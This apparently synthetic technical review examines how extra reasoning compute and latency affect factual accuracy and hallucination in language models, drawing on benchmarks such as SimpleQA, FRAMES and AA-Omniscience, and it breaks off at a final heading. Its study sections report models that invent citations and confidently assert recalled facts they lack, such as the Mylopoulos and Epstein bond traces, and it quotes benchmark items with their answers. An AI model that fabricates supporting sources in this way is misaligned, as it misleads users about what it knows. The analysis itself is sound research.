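# Trading Response Speed Against Factual Reliability in Language Models

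## What is traded: computation, waiting time and factual reliability

A language model answers questions by producing text based on patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Its answers can be fluent but false, and these errors, called hallucinations, are one of the main obstacles to using language models for factual work. Many current models can do extra computation before they answer a question. This costs money and usually makes the user wait, and how much it improves truthfulness depends a good deal on the question. People face a similar tradeoff, often deciding more accurately when they decide more slowly. Psychologists usually explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches the threshold for a decision.

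Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer one question, excluding the computation used to train it. Latency is the time a user waits for the answer. They often rise together, but a company can multiply inference compute while leaving latency almost unchanged.

### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it writes them in order. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so the model cannot start on the hundredth until it has the ninety-ninth. Microsoft's *Performance and latency*, a guide for customers who run OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, gives the resulting wait as a formula:

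total wait = time to first token + (time per token × number of tokens generated)

The length of the question affects the wait much less than the length of the answer. According to a rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Latency optimization*, halving the text a model writes cuts the wait by about half, while halving the text it reads may save only 1 to 5%.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before its answer. The trace consists of ordinary tokens, and the user waits for them whether or not the product displays them. Chat products usually make a wait feel shorter by streaming, or showing words as the model produces them. Streaming helps less with a reasoning model because the answer starts only after the trace ends.

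### Three ways to spend inference compute

The most common method is to have the model reason longer. Developers offer an effort setting that controls how long a model reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* page lists six levels: none, low, medium (the default), high, xhigh and max. Other developers let customers set a token budget for reasoning. With models that anyone can download, researchers sometimes use a cruder method, appending the word "Wait" whenever the model would otherwise stop reasoning, so that it continues.

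A system can also ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness so that the answers differ, and use a simple program to pick the most common answer. The attempts don't depend on each other, so they can all run at once.

The remaining method is to check claims. The model drafts an answer, picks out the factual statements, checks each one and corrects the draft. It can check them from memory or by looking them up. Looking them up can supply facts that the model didn't retain from training, which more reasoning alone cannot do.

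### Computation and waiting come apart

Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second, and ignore the short delay before the first token and the few tokens of the final answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) gives realistic lengths for reasoning traces. On short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote about 480 reasoning tokens on average at low effort. The smaller GPT-5 mini wrote about 300 at low effort and about 3,300 at high effort. Zhao, Hooi and Ng also drew up to 15 answers per question from several models.

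| What the model does | Tokens written | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| Writes one trace of 480 tokens | 480 | 5 seconds |
| Writes one trace of 3,300 tokens | 3,300 | 33 seconds |
| Writes 15 answers of 300 tokens each, in parallel | 4,500 | 3 seconds |

The 15 parallel answers take the most computation and the least time because, as OpenAI notes, tasks run in parallel take no longer than one. In practice, the wait is a little longer than 3 seconds because the vote can't happen until the slowest of the 15 answers is finished, and Microsoft warns that asking for several outputs in one request can add delay. The 4,500 tokens also cost money. Parallel answers are most attractive when hardware would otherwise stand idle, a point *EdgeReasoning* (2025) makes about models running on small devices.

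A model must write a draft before checking it, but it can then check separate claims in parallel. If a 300-token draft contains ten claims and each check takes 100 tokens, drafting and checking use 1,300 tokens in total. At 100 tokens per second, the user waits 13 seconds if the checks run one after another and about 4 seconds if they run together, plus the time for any corrections.

In mathematics, voting over many short attempts competes well with long reasoning, but on tasks with a long run of dependent steps, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports only a marginal gain from voting, far below the gain from a chain of thought. Some researchers have therefore tried to run parts of a single reasoning trace in parallel. In *ThreadWeaver*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to split its reasoning into separate threads where the problem allowed and to join them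 again afterwards. They measured latency by the longest thread instead of the total number of tokens. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 71.9%, against 72.2% for a comparable sequential model, and latency fell by a factor of 1.14 to 1.53 on five of them. The saving is modest, presumably because most steps in a proof or calculation depend on the step before.

Work on how to allocate inference compute has tended to count tokens and neglect waiting time. In *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025) account for token use and waiting time separately, and choose a method and an amount of computation for each question.

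Faster hardware also shortens the wait, without changing how much the model reasons. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on chips from the company Cerebras. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), the service writes up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed, which would put the standard service at roughly 54 tokens a second. A trace of 3,300 tokens therefore takes about a minute on the standard service and between 4 and 5 seconds on the fast one. The gain comes from moving less data. Writing for Cerebras, Er (2026) explains in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* that systems using ordinary graphics chips must fetch the model's stored numbers from memory again for each token, whereas Cerebras keeps them on the chip. The length of the wait is thus a poor measure of how much a model has reasoned unless the speed of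 the machine is also known.

### How to score an answer that may be "I don't know"

Measuring truthfulness takes more than one number because a model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it incorrectly, or abstain, for example by replying "I don't know". Most tests of language models count only correct answers. On these tests, a model that always guesses when it doesn't know will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that abstains, because each guess has some chance of earning a point.

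Four measures recur in the research:

- **Accuracy** is correct answers as a share of all questions.
- **Wrong-answer share** is wrong answers as a share of all questions. Zhao and colleagues call it the hallucination ratio.
- **Hallucination rate** is wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses this definition.
- **The AA-Omniscience Index** is correct answers minus wrong answers, per 100 questions. It runs from −100 to 100.

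The index belongs to a benchmark of 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built for Artificial Analysis. Models take the test without search and under instructions to answer only when confident. The exact formulas also make room for partly correct answers. If the reference answer is 24.8 and the model gives 25, the grader marks it partly correct. Writing *c* for correct answers, *p* for partly correct, *i* for incorrect and *a* for abstentions:

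index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

Now take an invented model that faces 100 questions, first with little reasoning and then with a lot, and gives no partly correct answers.

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 42 |
| Wrong | 30 | 42 |
| Abstentions | 30 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 42% |
| Wrong-answer share | 30% | 42% |
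| Hallucination rate | 50% | 72% |
| AA-Omniscience Index | 10 | 0 |

With longer reasoning, the model abstained on 14 fewer questions and gave two more right answers and twelve more wrong ones. Anyone who looks only at accuracy will conclude that the longer reasoning helped.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) suggests a score in which a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses some chosen penalty. The AA-Omniscience Index sets the penalty at one point. In the invented example, long reasoning scores higher only if the penalty is below one sixth of a point, because it adds two right answers and twelve wrong ones. A penalty that low might be fine for a pub quiz, but for drug doses a more suitable penalty would be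 nine points, which gives a positive score only to a model that gets more than 90% of its attempts right.

The other measures can also mislead. A model that abstains on every question is useless, but its hallucination rate and index are both zero, and it would have placed fourth out of 36 when Artificial Analysis first ran its benchmark. A model that gets 50 questions right and 50 wrong also has an index of zero. The hallucination rate can look alarming for a very good model because it leaves out every question the model got right. If a model answers 90 questions correctly and nine incorrectly and abstains on one, its rate is 90%, though the user sees a wrong answer on only nine questions in 100.

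Real models change rank depending on the measure. In tests by Wei and colleagues in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 38.2% of questions right and 60.8% wrong, and almost never abstained. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and abstained on the rest. GPT-4o ranks higher on accuracy, by nine points, but lower when wrong answers are subtracted from right ones, with a score of about −23 against −7.

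### The question sets

Much of the evidence on factual reliability comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that Wei and colleagues assembled at OpenAI. A typical question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Each question has a single answer that should not change over time, and the grader marks a wrong answer as wrong even when the model hedges it. The questions are deliberately hard, because the writers kept only those for which at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models was wrong. A model therefore probably scores well below what it would on everyday questions. After a third person answered a sample of 1,000 questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% had a faulty reference answer or ambiguous wording.

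In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found further problems with the original benchmark. It included 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and nearly a third of all its answers were dates. The Google team removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, reconciled conflicting sources and gave numerical answers an acceptable range. This left 1,000 questions, such as when the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born (June 24, 1896). Models are meant to answer them closed-book, from what they learned in training, without search or documents. The team classified only 3.7% of the questions as requiring any reasoning, so the set tests recall almost entirely.

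*Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (Krishna, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) describes FRAMES, a set of 824 human-written questions that each draw on between two and 15 Wikipedia articles. For example, to name the Pink Floyd album that came out the year Pablo Picasso died, a model has to recall that he died in 1973 and then find the album from that year, *The Dark Side of the Moon*. The set was designed for systems that can search, though researchers also use it to test models without search. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, answered 41% of the questions from memory and 66% when it could search in several rounds. Given every relevant article in advance, it still reached only 73%, and most of the remaining errors involved arithmetic, reading tables or converting the result into the form the question required. FRAMES therefore tests both knowledge and reasoning, and a higher score could come from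 an improvement in either.

### Deriving an answer and recalling one

Researchers first made the case for using more compute at inference in mathematics and programming, where a model can often derive the answer from the problem itself. A longer reasoning trace gives the model room to try another approach, notice a contradiction and return to an earlier step. The model can also test a candidate solution by substituting it into the equation or running the code.

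A model cannot infer Mohammed Racim's birthday, June 24, from the question or confirm it by calculation. Zhao and colleagues treat such details as "arbitrary facts", meaning that knowing others of the same kind, such as a thousand other artists' birthdays, doesn't help with this one. If the training data contained no trace of the date, a model without search can only guess, however long it reasons. If the date did leave a trace, but one too faint for the model to retrieve reliably on a quick attempt, extra computation may still help the model recall it.

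## Fourteen reasoning models given more time on factual questions

Zhao and colleagues at the National University of Singapore tested whether longer reasoning makes models more truthful by giving them the same factual questions several times and varying how long they reasoned. They first posted the study in September 2025 and later extended it to 14 models. The models, which could not search, answered 800 questions from SimpleQA, all of FRAMES and, in the later version, 600 questions from FACTS Parametric, a set meant to reflect what people want to know.

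The researchers lengthened the reasoning in one of three ways, depending on the model. Six models have an effort setting: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, o4-mini and gpt-oss-20b, and xAI's Grok-3 mini. Three take a token budget, which ranged from 256 to 2,048 tokens for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 1,024 to 4,096 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. For the other five, small open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, the researchers appended "Wait" up to 12 times.

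The wording of the prompt affects how readily a model abstains. The researchers told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to reply "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on more than 80% of the questions when given this instruction, so the researchers simply asked these two for the answer, and also told Claude to use its whole token budget. GPT-4o mini graded the answers, and its grades differed from human grades on two of the 300 answers the researchers checked.

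All the tests ran between June and November 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released much stronger models since.

### Turning reasoning on

Six of the models can also answer without reasoning, or in GPT-5's case with "minimal" effort, where it wrote no reasoning tokens. Zhao and colleagues compared that mode with modest reasoning, such as low effort or a small budget. The table below shows the SimpleQA results, with right answers minus wrong ones in the last column.

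| Model | Reasoning tokens when on | Accuracy (%), off → on | Wrong-answer share (%), off → on | Right minus wrong, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 477 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | −4.4 → 26.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 296 | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | −67.4 → −18.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | −16.5 → −25.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 534 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | −14.5 → −20.4 |
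| Qwen3-8B | 618 | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | −73.3 → −26.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 469 | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | −44.6 → −29.7 |

With reasoning on, GPT-5 doubled its accuracy and made fewer errors. It attempted more questions and got 74% of its attempts right, up from 45%, so its reliability improved by any of the usual measures.

With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose by almost ten points, but its share of wrong answers rose by 19. It abstained on 58% of the questions without reasoning and 30% with it. The share of its attempts that were right barely moved, from 30% to 32%, so it was mostly answering more often. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse with reasoning when wrong answers count against it, but its prompt changed along with its reasoning mode, so its comparison is less clean than the others.

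The two Qwen models lost about half a point of accuracy, which on 800 questions is four or five answers and could easily be chance. Their share of wrong answers fell sharply because they abstained much more often. Qwen3-8B's abstention rate rose from 19% to 67%, which is a considerable improvement for a model that answers so few questions correctly.

On FRAMES, where a model has to combine several facts, all six models gained accuracy. The gains ranged from 2.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4 to 50.3 points for GPT-5, which rose from 14.6% to 64.9%. Part of GPT-5's gain came from questions it had declined to answer, since it abstained on 75% of them when it wasn't reasoning. Its share of wrong answers also rose by five points.

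### Reasoning for longer

Models that were already reasoning gained very little accuracy from reasoning longer. o4-mini wrote over eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy stayed almost the same on all three question sets. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than two points while its traces nearly tripled in length. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained three to five points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, but nothing more at high effort, even though they wrote more than twice as many tokens.

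Wrong answers often became more common when the models reasoned for longer. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points as its average reasoning trace grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. The share rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, with each model's traces becoming more than eight times as long.

Two models, by contrast, gave a smaller share of wrong answers when given more time. Grok-3 mini's share fell by 4.4 points on SimpleQA, 8.0 on FACTS Parametric and 1.7 on FRAMES. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B is a small Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. Its share fell by over 12 points on SimpleQA as its reasoning traces grew from 530 to 1,580 tokens, but it still made more errors than the other small open models.

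Zhao and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on SimpleQA Verified and got similar results. They also tried a prompt that didn't mention abstaining. The models made far more errors at every reasoning length (Qwen3-8B got over 90% of the questions wrong), and again no model's errors fell steadily as it reasoned longer.

Later tests on other material found less of a rise. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark about things that do not exist, found that reasoning models invented facts more often than non-reasoning models, but that a larger reasoning budget did not make this worse. gpt-oss-20b invented facts less often at medium effort than at low, in contrast to its 25-point rise on SimpleQA. However, it tended to exceed the token limit at medium and high effort, which may have distorted the comparison. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested two newer models on questions about a simulated grid world.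 GPT-5.5's hallucination rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% from no reasoning to high effort, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's went from 7.2% with no reasoning to 8.1% at maximum effort. That test does not require models to recall facts about the real world, so its results are only loosely relevant to SimpleQA.

### When a small budget cuts reasoning short

The two Gemini models are an exception to the flat accuracy curves. On SimpleQA, both gained more than six points as their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, then stopped improving. They seem to have gained because 256 tokens often weren't enough for them to finish reasoning.

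One FRAMES question asks who would have been the British prime minister when Princess Diana was ten, had she been born three years earlier. With a budget of 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered Harold Macmillan. The published summary of its reasoning breaks off just after it works out a birth year of 1958. With 512 tokens, it also worked out that she would have turned ten in July 1968, and it correctly answered Harold Wilson. This was typical of the model on FRAMES. When its budget rose from 256 to 512 tokens, 71.5% of the errors it avoided became correct answers.

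Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to abstain when the token limit cut off its reasoning. One SimpleQA question was about the amount of the bond on which a Florida jail released Jeffrey Epstein in July 2006. With 256 tokens, the model said it didn't know. With 512, it answered $2 million, after a reasoning summary in which CNN, *The New York Times* and court documents all supposedly agreed on that figure. The model had no access to these sources, and the reference answer is $3,000. Finishing the reasoning therefore helped when the remaining steps were doing arithmetic and recalling a well-known list of prime ministers, but hurt when the model didn't know the fact.

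### More attempts, more errors

To find out why longer reasoning produced more errors in some models and fewer in others, Zhao and colleagues compared pairs of answers that the same model had given to the same question at two reasoning lengths. They kept the pairs in which exactly one answer was wrong and checked whether the other was correct or an abstention.

It was nearly always an abstention. Of the new errors that gpt-oss-20b made on SimpleQA at high effort, 95.0% were on questions it had declined at low effort. On the other two question sets the figure was above 85%. The models that improved did so in the same way. When Grok-3 mini avoided an error at high effort on SimpleQA, it did so by abstaining in 93.1% of cases and by finding the right answer in only 6.9%. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B the abstentions came to 88.8%. (Abstention also accounts for most of the errors that models avoided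 in the study's separate test of voting over several answers.)

The effort setting therefore partly controls how often a model attempts an answer, and raising it makes some models answer more often and others less often. A company that raises the setting to improve recall may instead get only this change, with no improvement in recall.

The counts fit two explanations. Longer reasoning might lower the confidence a model needs before it answers, or it might raise the model's confidence without making it more accurate. The reasoning traces of gpt-oss-20b suggest the second.

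### The Mylopoulos example

One SimpleQA question asks what year John Mylopoulos, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, became a fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The reference answer is 1993. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b listed 2011, 2012 and 2014 as possible years, wrote that it was uncertain, and abstained.

At high effort, the model began just as unsure, suggesting 2008, then 2004, then "maybe in 2005". After that, it mostly added support for 2005. It first cited a sentence it had supposedly read, which said that Mylopoulos became a fellow in 2005. It then wrote that his CV "maybe" lists the award under that year, and a little later treated that entry as evidence for the date. Next, it described the AAAI's website as listing him among the fellows of 2005, and gave other names from the same list. The model could open neither the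 CV nor the website. It wrote "I'm fairly sure it's 2005" and gave that as its answer, despite the instruction to answer only when sure. Early in the trace, it had also written that the AAAI first named fellows in 2001, which would have ruled out the correct year.

Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. A simpler mechanism may be enough to explain it. Once a date appears a dozen times in the trace, next to words like "I recall", the model is presumably more likely to write it again.

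A second trace shows the same model rejecting correct information. The FRAMES question asks for the main villain of a game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* released ten years earlier. The answer is Handsome Jack, from *Borderlands 2*. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b abstained. At high effort, it assumed that *Wonderlands* came out in 2024, settled on a game from 2014 and made up a villain for it, an alien ship named the Ark. Late in the trace, it wrote down the right pair of games with the right years, 2012 and 2022, but wrongly concluded that they were not ten years apart and returned to the Ark.

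These individual traces were chosen as illustrations. The researchers also measured how far into a trace the wrong final answer first appears. On SimpleQA, it appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort, which they took as a sign that the model commits earlier. But the high-effort traces were over eight times as long, so the guess probably came later in tokens, about three times as far in. Far more of the trace does come after the guess at high effort, and the guess keeps recurring there.

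### What extra computation cannot add

Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect little from longer reasoning on such questions. It concerns arbitrary facts such as Mohammed Racim's birthday. Take one such question with *m* possible answers, all equally likely to someone who knows nothing about the matter. Then let

- *A* be the correct answer,
- *M* be the trained model, including everything stored in it,
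- *T* be the transcript, meaning everything the model writes in response to the question, in one long trace or in many short attempts,
- *R* be the final answer.

*I*(*X*; *Y*), the mutual information between two things, is the amount by which learning *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. It is zero when *Y* has no bearing on *X*. The theorem is

*I*(*A*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *T*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *M*)

By the data-processing inequality, the final answer can contain no more information about the truth, *A*, than the transcript does, and the transcript can contain no more than the trained model does. If Mylopoulos had become a fellow in another year, the training data might have been different, and so might the model. But each token of the transcript depends only on the model, the question, the text so far and some randomness, so with the model held fixed, a different truth would not change the transcript.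 The final answer depends only on the question, the transcript and perhaps more randomness.

A second result, Fano's inequality, turns the limit on information into a limit on accuracy:

error rate ≥ 1 − (*I*(*A*; *M*) + log 2) / log *m*

The logarithms are natural, so information is measured in nats. With 1,000 possible answers, log *m* is about 6.91, and log 2 is about 0.69. If the model has stored nothing about the fact, the error rate is at least 1 − 0.69/6.91, or 90%, however long the model reasons. This bound is loose, since a blind guess would be wrong 99.9% of the time. If the model has stored 2 nats, enough to narrow 1,000 candidates to about 135, the error rate is at least 1 − 2.69/6.91, or 61%. At about 6.2 nats, the bound reaches zero and no longer rules out any error rate.

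The error rate in this formula includes abstentions. Zhao and colleagues therefore derive another version, for wrong answers alone:

wrong-answer share ≥ share of questions attempted − (*I*(*A*; *M*) + log 2) / log *m*

If each question has 1,000 candidate answers and the model has not stored the correct one, a model that attempts 30% of such questions must get at least 20% of all of them wrong, and one that attempts 80% must get at least 70% wrong. The results for gpt-oss-20b fit this pattern. If longer reasoning makes a model attempt more questions whose answers it has not stored, nearly all the extra attempts will fail.

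The theorem sets a ceiling but doesn't show how close a given model comes to it. Models can still improve by recovering facts that are stored but hard to retrieve, and GPT-5's results suggest that it has many of these. Its accuracy on SimpleQA doubled when it reasoned without search, so apart from a few lucky guesses, it must have already stored the additional answers. It is unclear why accuracy rises so much over the first few hundred tokens of reasoning and so little over the next few thousand. Perhaps the early tokens recover most of the facts that reasoning can recover, leaving mainly those the model never stored.

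Many questions also mix recall with reasoning. In the question about Princess Diana, the model must recall her year of birth and a list of prime ministers, and the rest is arithmetic. The theorem doesn't rule out gains on the arithmetic.

It also does not limit a model that can search, because a search engine is a second source of information about *A*, so the ceiling depends on the model and the source together. Extra computation can help up to that higher ceiling, for example in reading and comparing the documents the search returns.

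### Two papers with different findings

Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning can Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They trained six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on reasoning traces written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. For some of the traces, they gave those two models relevant paths from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between people, places and things. These hints raised the share of traces with the right answer from 51% to 67%. The trained models then answered 22,600 questions from six sets without hints or search. Many of the questions require linking several facts.

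The smallest models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, gained as much as ten points over their original versions. Models with 3 billion or more gained only slightly. Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of reasoning length by running the 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with budgets from 256 to 8,192 tokens. They cut reasoning traces off at the maximum or added "Wait" to prolong them. Accuracy rose up to 2,048 tokens and then levelled off. Overall, they estimated the benefit of extra inference compute at 2 to 8%.

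The conflict with the Singapore results is smaller than the titles suggest. The traces these models trained on averaged roughly 900 to 1,400 tokens, so a 256-token limit stops them partway, as it did with Gemini. The gain up to 2,048 tokens comes largely from letting a model finish. Beyond that point, both studies found that more reasoning adds little. Zhang and colleagues also did not count abstentions separately from wrong answers, so their results would not show a rise in wrong answers like GPT-5 mini's.

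They also had the 32-billion-parameter model answer each question 16 times. The share of questions with at least one correct answer kept rising with the number of attempts, but a user would have to know the answer already to pick out the right one. Majority voting did best with two answers and got worse with more. Even that peak is doubtful, because the scoring counted ties as correct and any two different answers make a tie. A later version of the work, *Follow the Path* (Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas, 2026), emphasizes the knowledge graph instead of longer reasoning. Its headline gain of 6 to 14 points again comes from drawing several answers and counting a question as solved if any of them is right.

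*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines how training a model to reason affects its factual accuracy. It compares reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on all of SimpleQA and on 17,944 questions from TriviaQA, an easier trivia set, and groups the models by how their developers trained them. Some developers first train a model on worked examples of long reasoning and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can verify, mostly in mathematics and coding. Others use only one of these steps. The table gives accuracy in percent for the non-reasoning counterpart and then the reasoning model.

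| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | Qwen3-32B | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Examples only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
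| Examples only | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

All four models trained with both examples and reinforcement learning improved on both question sets. The three trained with only reinforcement learning mostly got worse, some badly. The five trained with only examples lost between 0.4 and 9.6 points on average across the two sets.

Yao and colleagues found two patterns in the wrong answers of reasoning models. A model may repeat the same faulty idea until it reaches its length limit, or it may give a final answer that doesn't match its reasoning. One model concluded in its reasoning that Freddie Keppard founded a jazz band, then named Fred Hager in its answer. On SimpleQA, repetition occurred in 17.8% of the wrong answers from a model trained only by reinforcement learning, compared with 5.6% for a model trained with both steps. Mismatches were rarer, at 4.6% and 1.0%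 respectively. Most wrong answers showed neither pattern, so the two can explain only some of the errors.

They also tested calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They asked each question ten times and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.146 to 0.120 for the one model they tested from the group with both steps. It grew for the three they tested from the other groups, with the largest increase in Qwen3-14B, from 0.110 to 0.183. Poor calibration matters for abstention because it leaves a model little basis for deciding when to say "I don't know". A further experiment looked for signs of uncertainty in the models' internal states, but it deserves less weight because nine of the ten accuracy figures in its results are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, which suggests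 a mistake in the table.

Training methods may help explain why reasoning affected the models in the Singapore study so differently. The small Qwen3 models, whose accuracy on SimpleQA did not improve when they reasoned, learned to reason from examples only, according to Yao and colleagues. But the evidence is not strong, because Yao and colleagues compared models of different sizes that others had already trained on different data. In some cases, the non-reasoning counterpart was not the model the developers had started from.

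Yao and colleagues also define hallucination differently. They measured only accuracy, so a model that learned to abstain instead of guessing wrongly would get no credit for it, and if it also lost a few correct answers, it would appear to hallucinate more. This can matter a lot. In their comparison, Qwen3-14B had an accuracy of 5.2% on SimpleQA, against 7.8% for its non-reasoning counterpart, and they counted that as a rise in hallucination. When Zhao and colleagues turned on reasoning in the same model, its accuracy fell from 4.0% to 3.4%, but its share of wrong answers also fell, from 48.6% to 33.1%.

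## Why some thinking helps a model recall a fact

GPT-5 doubled its accuracy on SimpleQA by reasoning for a few hundred tokens, although there was almost nothing to work out in the questions. Most of the extra correct answers probably came from facts the model had already stored but did not give when it answered immediately.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why reasoning helps recall in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with or without reasoning. They used the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set built from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" The models had no access to search, and the researchers sampled up to 100 answers to each question in each mode.

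About a tenth of the SimpleQA Verified questions are labeled as requiring multiple steps or reasoning. If reasoning helped by breaking questions into parts, it should have helped most on these. It helped no more on them than on the simple questions, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro it is unclear whether it helped on them at all. The comparison is rough because there are so few complex questions, but it suggests that reasoning helped with recall itself.

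### What a model can reach in many attempts

A model that answers the same question repeatedly may get it wrong nine times and right the tenth. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If *p* is the chance of a correct answer on one attempt at a given question, then

pass@k = the average over all questions of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Researchers estimate this by drawing *n* answers to a question and counting the correct ones, *c*. The standard estimate, which *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sets out, is

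1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If 5 answers out of 100 are correct, pass@10 comes to 42%.

Large values of *k* help show what reasoning does. If reasoning only made likely answers likelier, raising pass@1 on each question from 10% to 50%, pass@100 would be almost 100% with or without it. A gap that persists at *k* = 100 must therefore come from questions on which the model almost never succeeds without reasoning. For example, a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a pass@100 of 63%, and a 0.1% chance gives only 10%.

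Gekhman and colleagues found such a gap in all three models on both question sets, and it was often wider at large *k* than at *k* = 1. They conclude that reasoning helps models recall facts that they effectively could not recall otherwise. The largest gain, a near doubling for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, may partly reflect different sampling settings. Following the developer's advice, the researchers sampled from a narrower range of likely words with reasoning off than with it on, which alone makes rare answers less likely. Gemini 2.5 Flash still gained when its settings were the same in both modes.

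A high pass@100 is also of limited use to someone who sees only one answer. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that at large *k* the measure mainly shows whether the model has any chance of answering a question correctly, and hardly reflects how reliably it does so. For example, a model that guesses a different year each time will eventually guess the right one.

### Filler in place of reasoning

One possible explanation is that thinking gives the model more computation, regardless of what it writes. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before producing the next token. Each token in a reasoning trace adds another pass, and later passes can use the intermediate results of earlier ones.

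To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. Pass@1 rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. With its own traces, the model scored about 28% and 57% on nearly the same questions, so filler seems to account for most of the gain when the model answers once. Over many attempts, the model scored lower with filler of any length than with real reasoning.

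The model might work better in reasoning mode, whatever the trace contains, because of how Google trained it. To test this, the researchers also tried a trace with "Let me think." written only once, which keeps the model in reasoning mode but removes nearly all the extra computation. The short trace did consistently worse than the full-length filler.

One question asks what year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted the chemist Mary Engle Pennington. The model answered 2019 without reasoning. With reasoning, it gave the correct year, 2018, after a trace that only restated the question and planned a web search it could not run. It also answered 2018 with the long filler, but answered incorrectly with the single sentence. A miss by one year could easily be luck, so the averages are better evidence than this case.

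On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit of adding filler grew until the input reached about 2,048 tokens, then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. This may partly explain why models in the Singapore study gained so little accuracy from traces of several thousand tokens.

Early studies found that filler did not help language models, and later ones found that models could use it if trained to. Some recent models can use it without such training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to 72% on questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. The researchers could also read recalled facts from the model's internal states while it processed the filler.

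### Recalling the neighbours of a fact

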